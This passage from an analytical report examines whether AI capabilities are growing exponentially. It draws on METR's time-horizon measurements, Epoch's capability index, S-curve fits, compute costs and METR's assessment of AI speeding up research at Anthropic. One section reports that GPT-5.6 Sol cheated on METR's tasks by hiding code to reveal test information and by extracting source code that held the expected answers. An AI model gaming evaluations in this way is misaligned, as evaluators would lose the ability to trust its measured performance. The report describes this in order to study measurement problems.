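In the formula for h, if α goes up by the same amount every year and β stays the same, h grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from a related formula, and their rescaled estimates followed almost exactly the same line as METR's time horizons plotted on a logarithmic scale. The same test results can therefore be described as a steady rise in ability or an exponential rise in hours, depending on the units used.

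METR plots the time horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use the release dates to estimate the time horizons. The steady upward trend is a real finding because the models could have fallen on a flat line or an irregular one.

### How fast it has grown

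METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. A quantity that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) each year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Doubling time, old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 48 times | 196 days |
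| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | about 330 times | 165 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 5,000 times | 109 days |

Any extrapolation depends heavily on the starting year. If a model's time horizon is one hour today, three more years at the growth rate since 2019 would bring it to about 48 hours, a little over a working week. At the growth rate since 2024, it would reach about 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

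Later starting years give shorter doubling times, which would fit growth that is faster than exponential. But the choice of tasks also affects the rate. The new tasks and the new software for running them were enough to cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR's confidence interval for the 131 days runs from 107 to 161, or between about a fivefold and an elevenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the faster trend, suggests that other abilities may have grown more slowly, because the tasks mostly involve coding, which AI companies have put disproportionate effort into improving.

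### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that the best models often fail, and it has had trouble finding enough of them. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all 228 tasks have no valid human timing.

The results for strong models are therefore imprecise. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the exact figure literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could already do most of them. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that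 only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A month later a different problem appeared. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model submitted intermediate answers with hidden code that revealed information about the tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with these runs, and the result depended almost entirely on the decision:

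| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a sensible guess, but it relies on the trend, so the model can't count as independent evidence that the trend continued.

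Errors in the human times may have little effect on the estimated doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the fact that METR timed few people on each task, that some of them failed, and that other times were guesses. If METR's timed workers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the time horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every time horizon by the same number moves a straight line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

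ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for one possible error that would affect the slope. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, the newest models have longer time horizons than METR estimated, and the true doubling time is shorter.

### Is half the time good enough?

The result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus responded that 50% success is a low bar. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, considers unreliability the models' central problem, and a chart based on 50% success reveals little about it. Even if the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks at that level, they still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

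METR reports that the 80% time horizon has grown at a very similar rate to the 50% one, and infers that time horizons at higher levels of reliability probably have too. It hasn't measured the 99% time horizon. Doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

If the fitted curve's β is the same for every model, the 80% time horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% time horizon, and both have the same doubling time. For GPT-5 the fraction was about one-fifth. Extending its curve to 99% success gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds, 280 times shorter than the 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. At one doubling every 131 days, the 99% time horizon would take nearly three years to reach 2 hours 17 minutes. This is only an extrapolation, and a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths may be badly off at the extremes. Still, it suggests that Marcus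 is right about the level of reliability and METR may well be right about its rate of growth. Someone who wants an AI to do a job unsupervised can expect to wait years after the 50% time horizon has reached the length of that job.

Marcus also warned against assuming that the doubling will continue. A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it doesn't keep growing at that rate. METR's past data can't rule out a similar slowdown, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first.

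### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, published a more technical criticism in October 2026. METR's formula assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a person doubles. Going from two minutes to four should therefore add as much difficulty as going from two hours to four.

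They tested the assumption on METR's data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI models, by replacing the straight line in the formula with a curve that could rise more steeply in some places than in others. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes.

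A model therefore needs only a little more ability to cross the flat stretch from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon, but substantially more to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that their curve was better and not just more complicated, they fitted it to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. It predicted these results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, including versions of the Brier score. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same results.

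Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding undermines a common reading of the chart, that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. It also makes extrapolation riskier. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep growing with length in the same way beyond that. If tasks lasting weeks are hardly harder for AI than tasks lasting days, time horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the models. If difficulty instead climbs steeply with length, time horizons could grow slowly even when the models improve a lot.

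### From test tasks to real work

METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and the result often can't be scored automatically. In its original study, METR found that AI models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

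In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate their time horizons on METR's chart, then compared these with the companies' figures. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

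A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend, by about 22 months at one doubling every 131 days. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, which would mean the gap is widening. The evidence is limited, because it covers four months at one company and Naam compared the internal data with estimates instead of direct METR measurements. If the pattern lasts, the exponential growth on METR's tasks will overstate how fast AI is improving at ordinary research.

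### METR's newest measure

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities have become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth per year, between the rates METR had calculated for models since 2023 and since 2024.

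The models did less well on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and maths to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a program can check each answer immediately, and is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm. Forecasting is only partly suited to this training. A well-worded question about next year's election will have a definite answer, but nobody can check a forecast against it until the votes are counted.

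## Whether measured progress is speeding up or levelling off

METR's software tasks no longer measure the best models precisely. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, covers more kinds of test, which makes it easier to see whether progress has sped up or begun to level off.

### How the ECI joins many tests into one scale

No single benchmark can measure AI progress for long. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. No one test suits both GPT-4, from 2023, and a model from 2026, because a test hard enough for the newer model would be too hard for GPT-4. The ECI, which Epoch AI launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, links such tests through models tested on more than one of them.

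The method gives each model one number for its ability, θ, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty b and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope means that scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the results.

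Suppose the oldest of three models scores 50% on an easy test and the middle one scores 90%. On a harder test, the middle model scores 10% and the latest scores 50%. If both tests have the same slope, going from 50% to 90% on the easy test takes the same gain in ability as going from 10% to 50% on the hard one. The latest model is therefore as far ahead of the middle one as the middle one is ahead of the oldest, even though the oldest and the latest never took the same test.

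The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. In theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the formula and doesn't resolve Lewis's objection that capability has no natural unit. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that relationship, if ECI scores rise faster, time horizons are also doubling faster.

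Faults in its benchmarks also affect the ECI. Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests. Epoch also takes some scores from developers' reports, though it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards to limit cherry-picking.

### A faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and found that the record score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, then by about 15 points a year until the end of 2025. At five points per doubling, time horizons would have doubled about every seven and a half months before April 2024 and about every four months afterwards. Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration in METR's own data, of 40% starting in October 2024, compared with 90% on the ECI. The ECI figure depends partly on models from before 2023, whose scores are very uncertain.

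The change came at about the time that companies began to release reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In a later analysis, with data up to the end of August 2026, Epoch AI left out models from before 2023 and drew separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, and the record among reasoning models by 14. The line for reasoning models also started nearly five points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

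| Model | Released | ECI | Epoch's trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 (non-reasoning) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 (non-reasoning) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 (reasoning) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 (reasoning) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 (reasoning) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 (reasoning) |

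Epoch fitted the lines to the first five models in the table, among others, so only the last row tests a prediction. For a record-setting model in early November, the trend implied a score of about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that the score is "just one data point".

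Epoch's scores also change after publication, because it recalculates the whole scale as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an ECI of 166 for the model, which had risen to 169 by November. Three points equals more than two months of progress at the current rate, so it would be unwise to read much into a single record or a short gap between records.

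The summer of 2026 shows how misleading such a gap can be. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, and by mid-August neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 had beaten it, while the trend line had moved two points above it. This could have looked like a plateau, but by November the record was more than 11 points higher. Long gaps have also become rare. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no model since has led for much longer than three months.

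### Eight curves and four measures

Two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, so a better fit doesn't prove that progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter test, comparing eight curves by how well each predicted results not used to fit it.

The researchers used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, in which models write code for machine-learning problems. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers the researchers estimated from the data.

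| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | A steady pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a + bt for each group | A jump, then a different steady pace |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b changing once | One change of pace, at any date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
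| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Faster acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

On METR's measure, which is already a logarithm, any upward bend means growth faster than exponential.

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions against later models. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the check, continuing until they ran out of data. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. To see whether a curve had ranked first by luck, they removed data points one at a time and checked whether the ranking changed.

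On three of the four measures, a single straight line fit the data less well than the alternatives. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best across those three, showing a one-off jump with reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine the growth rate.

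The difference matters for extrapolation. If the two lines are right, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since. If one of the accelerating curves is right, the doubling time is still shrinking. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore much better than the evidence that progress is still speeding up. No one could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed, so the best description of the past would not have helped a forecaster in early 2024 predict the jump.

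Epoch's test was also unlikely to detect progress levelling off, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Only the curves made of separate or bent lines allow progress to slow down.

### The speed-up may be narrower than it looks

The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted the results best and there was no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. There may also be too little data to show acceleration, since the results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

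The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning, and Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to check. *How to game the METR plot* similarly points out that only 14 of the tasks used to measure time horizons fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that these were mostly cybersecurity and machine-learning problems of the kind OpenAI had openly targeted.

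Results outside mathematics and programming are mixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This progress is fast, although a computer can check who has won a game, just as it can check results in mathematics and programming. In July, Epoch saw little evidence that models could learn from experience when they played a complicated board game repeatedly.

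Epoch also gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded in October that they could not yet do its staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models, which had the highest ECI scores, also fell short of the standard expected of an employee. A record ECI is therefore weak evidence about work of this kind. Models could still be improving quickly at such work without reaching that standard, but nobody has tracked their progress for long enough to say whether it sped up in 2024.

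### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that growth is exponential. It argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued growth. METR had considered an S-curve in its original study and put the turning point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to newer data and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

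The researchers compared an S-curve with METR's exponential on the 15 models that had set records on METR's chart, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. By their measure, the S-curve had an error of 27 and the exponential 340. The comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, as they acknowledge, because they fitted it to hours and measured error on the same scale, while METR fits the logarithm of hours.

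The choice between a linear and a logarithmic fit strongly affects how much each model influences the curve. If a curve predicts a two-minute time horizon for a model whose actual horizon is one minute, it is wrong by a factor of two but by only one minute. A linear fit gives that error little weight compared with a ten-minute error for a model with a two-hour horizon. The few newest models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and six years of earlier growth have almost no influence. A logarithmic fit treats equal ratios as equal errors, so it gives early models as much weight as late ones. Ge and colleagues also judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it, whereas Epoch judged its curves on later results.

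Their second model offers a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a model's time horizon, h, as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the capability of the base model, which comes mainly from more data and larger models. R is the contribution of reasoning, and is zero for models without it. The γs set the size of each effect. Both B and R follow S-curves over time. In this account, base models drove the early growth, and reasoning kept the total rising as they began to level off. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

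Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about the product of several technologies' S-curves, when the curves are identical and their turning points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first turning point, all the curves grow exponentially, and so does their product. Each time one levels off, the product grows more slowly, and after the last turning point it stops growing. A long run of nearly exponential growth can therefore consist of a series of breakthroughs, each with its own limit, and such a run will end if no new breakthrough arrives.

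This is a plausible account of how technologies develop, but the simplified version implies that growth slows at every turning point, whereas METR and Epoch both measured a speed-up in 2024. The fitted version can account for the speed-up because it adds reasoning as a new technology partway through. That also makes it harder to test, since its defenders can add another breakthrough whenever progress is faster than the model predicts.

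Ge and colleagues present their forecast of a plateau mainly to show how fragile the other forecasts are. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone can't rule out either possibility.

### Comparing the S-curve with later models

Their simple S-curve still implies a ceiling that later results can test. An S-curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at its turning point. Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling, but we can estimate it roughly from the models released around the date of the turning point. According to tdo, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, had a time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. If the curve passes close to those results, its ceiling is between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

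| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon | Multiple of a three-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | over 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | about 13 |

METR added the first of these results, for Claude Opus 4.5, to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but Ge and colleagues didn't include the model among the 15 they used. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes.

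Progress did not level off where the simple S-curve put the limit, even after adjusting for a change in how it was measured. The later results come from METR's revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55%. Raising the estimated ceiling by the same proportion puts it between about 4 hours 45 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, less than half of the 12 hours that Cotra reports for Claude Opus 4.6. The low end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is also well above the adjusted ceiling.

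There has been less time to test the second model. Its turning point for reasoning was in June 2026, and an S-curve can at most double after its turning point. Base models should add little, because their turning point was a year and a half earlier. Faisal reports that METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November. If that continues until June 2027, they will have grown about tenfold in a year, which is more than the model allows. Naam found slower growth in OpenAI's internal time horizon, which would fit a plateau in reasoning, but four months of data is too little to establish one.

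METR's general objection to fitting S-curves is that the ceiling is almost impossible to estimate before growth has visibly slowed. For example, two S-curves that start at 1 and nearly double each year, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, would reach about 7.5 and 7.9 after three years. That 6% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. This weakens claims that the ceiling is far away as much as claims to have found it.

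### Knowing that growth must end doesn't say when

Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve). He accepts that no exponential can last for ever. Several generations of aircraft engine each improved and then reached a limit, and airspeed records levelled off at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. That history looks a lot like the product of S-curves that Ge and colleagues describe.

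Alexander objects to assuming that the levelling-off is about to start. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to steady, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to slow, but it didn't. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues first in this list of premature S-curves. The examples show that experts can predict a plateau far too early, but he picked them for that reason, so they don't show how often such predictions are wrong.

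He thinks the best way to date a plateau is to understand the process behind the growth, as an epidemiologist can by working out how many people are still open to infection. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends a rule known as Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. For a trend that has lasted s years, the version he uses gives:

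Chance that it ends within t more years = t / (s + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the trend has lasted seven years (s = 7). It then has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander says the rule counts from the last time a trend changed shape, and Epoch found that progress sped up in April 2024. The faster trend was about two years old when he wrote, so the same formula gives it roughly a 50% chance of changing again within two years. The formula does not predict whether that change would be a slowdown or a further speed-up.

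## What drives the growth and whether it can last

Lindy's Law is for people who know nothing about a trend's causes, but the main causes of AI progress are known. Companies train models with more and more computing power, researchers find algorithms that make better use of it, and AI now does some of the research. The growth can last only as long as these causes do, and each has its own limits.

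### Computing power

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth is exponential, but much slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Bogaart and colleagues mention some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between two generations of chips.

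The total stock of AI chips has grown faster than new sales. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to about the same rate.

Training runs have grown faster still. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable AI models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, although about half of these models, including many of the newest, have no estimate. If a developer's training runs grow 4.3-fold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of the supply it needs rises 1.7-fold a year. A developer that starts with 5% would need about 75% after five years. Training for longer can delay this, but eventually training runs can't grow faster than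 the supply of chips.

Money may run out first. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Three more years of growth at fourfold a year would take its spending from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion. Customers can pay for some of this, and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion. But revenue would also have to quadruple every year to keep up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported in spring 2026 that revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but warned that growth might slow now that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. AI companies also depend on investors, so a lasting fall in AI shares would make new data centres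 harder to finance. Data centres also need electricity, and power plants and grid connections can take years to build.

Chips are already scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Todd noted that the price of computing power, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months. Better chips relieve some of the shortage. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments at the same time.

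### Better algorithms

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple way to combine chips and algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the computing power, it is a threefold "compute multiplier". Then:

Effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms make it go three times as far, effective compute grows twelvefold.

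Companies keep their best methods secret, so outsiders can't observe the multipliers directly and have to look at prices instead. Stewart reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that for three years the price of the same AI performance has dropped by nearly half every quarter, or about 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. Cheaper chips explain part of the drop. If computing power became 30% cheaper each year, as it usually had, everything else would account for about a ninefold annual gain.

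The ninefold figure tracks how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, which can happen faster than new abilities arrive, so even this figure isn't a pure measure of algorithmic progress. For instance, a company can train a small, cheap model on a large model's answers, but this doesn't help it build the first large model.

Some algorithmic gains are also hard to repeat. Reasoning models improved quickly while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute. If that share is 1%, a company can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to its total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses half the total, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's own tasks showed no sign of this by November 2026, when time horizons were still growing about tenfold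 a year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research could offset these limits. The most detailed evidence that this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, training compute and the benchmark results of released and unreleased models.

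METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main results, and Lorica reports a further result that includes other developers.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
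| The same, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At the central estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Todd had suspected in the spring that an unusually large training run might explain the strong results of Claude Mythos Preview.

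METR guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing these details could help other developers go faster. As Cotra notes, the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which is some reassurance, but it depends on companies for access.

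*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

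### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models matters because the argument about forecasting concerns AI in general. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

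Soon after METR published, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a third explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread. Anthropic's speed-up may, like OpenAI's a year earlier, be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models caused the faster rise in the ECI record that began in 2024, and Anthropic's own trend didn't change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since they weren't good enough in 2024.

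If Anthropic was catching up, that would explain why the speed-up looks smaller when other companies are included. In that case, its progress should continue at the new pace without accelerating further. If AI is instead doing more and more of the work, progress should keep accelerating, both at Anthropic and at other companies with equally capable models.

Anthropic's data so far can't settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with the first Mythos model and no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump combined with a smaller increase in pace, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits quite well. In that case, assuming the pace has doubled overstates how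 much faster Anthropic will be next year.

### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be giving researchers about a tenfold boost. This estimate depends on a chain of assumptions. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The first is that effective compute measures capability, so doubling the pace means twice as many doublings of effective compute each year. Suppose chips and algorithms used to contribute one doubling each. The new pace requires four doublings, and chips still contribute only one, so algorithms have to contribute three, three times as many as before. If algorithms had contributed two doublings for every one from chips, they would need to go from two to five, or 2.5 times as many. Cotra estimates a multiple of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to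 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next she assumes that researchers need labour and chips for experiments in about equal measure. The standard formula from economics, called Cobb–Douglas, is then:

Research output = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With the same number of chips, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives a speed-up of four to nine times, an estimate that would change substantially with a different exponent on labour.

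| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double research output | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

The last assumption is that good ideas become harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more each month just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up would be about tenfold, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

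A tenfold speed-up in this sense is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed. That would achieve more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally reported a similar number, about 12. But METR gave those polls little weight because staff had answered them without much thought, and self-reports have misled it before. In METR's trial from early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, even though they thought it was making them faster (METR, 2026).

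### Checking the tenfold figure against code

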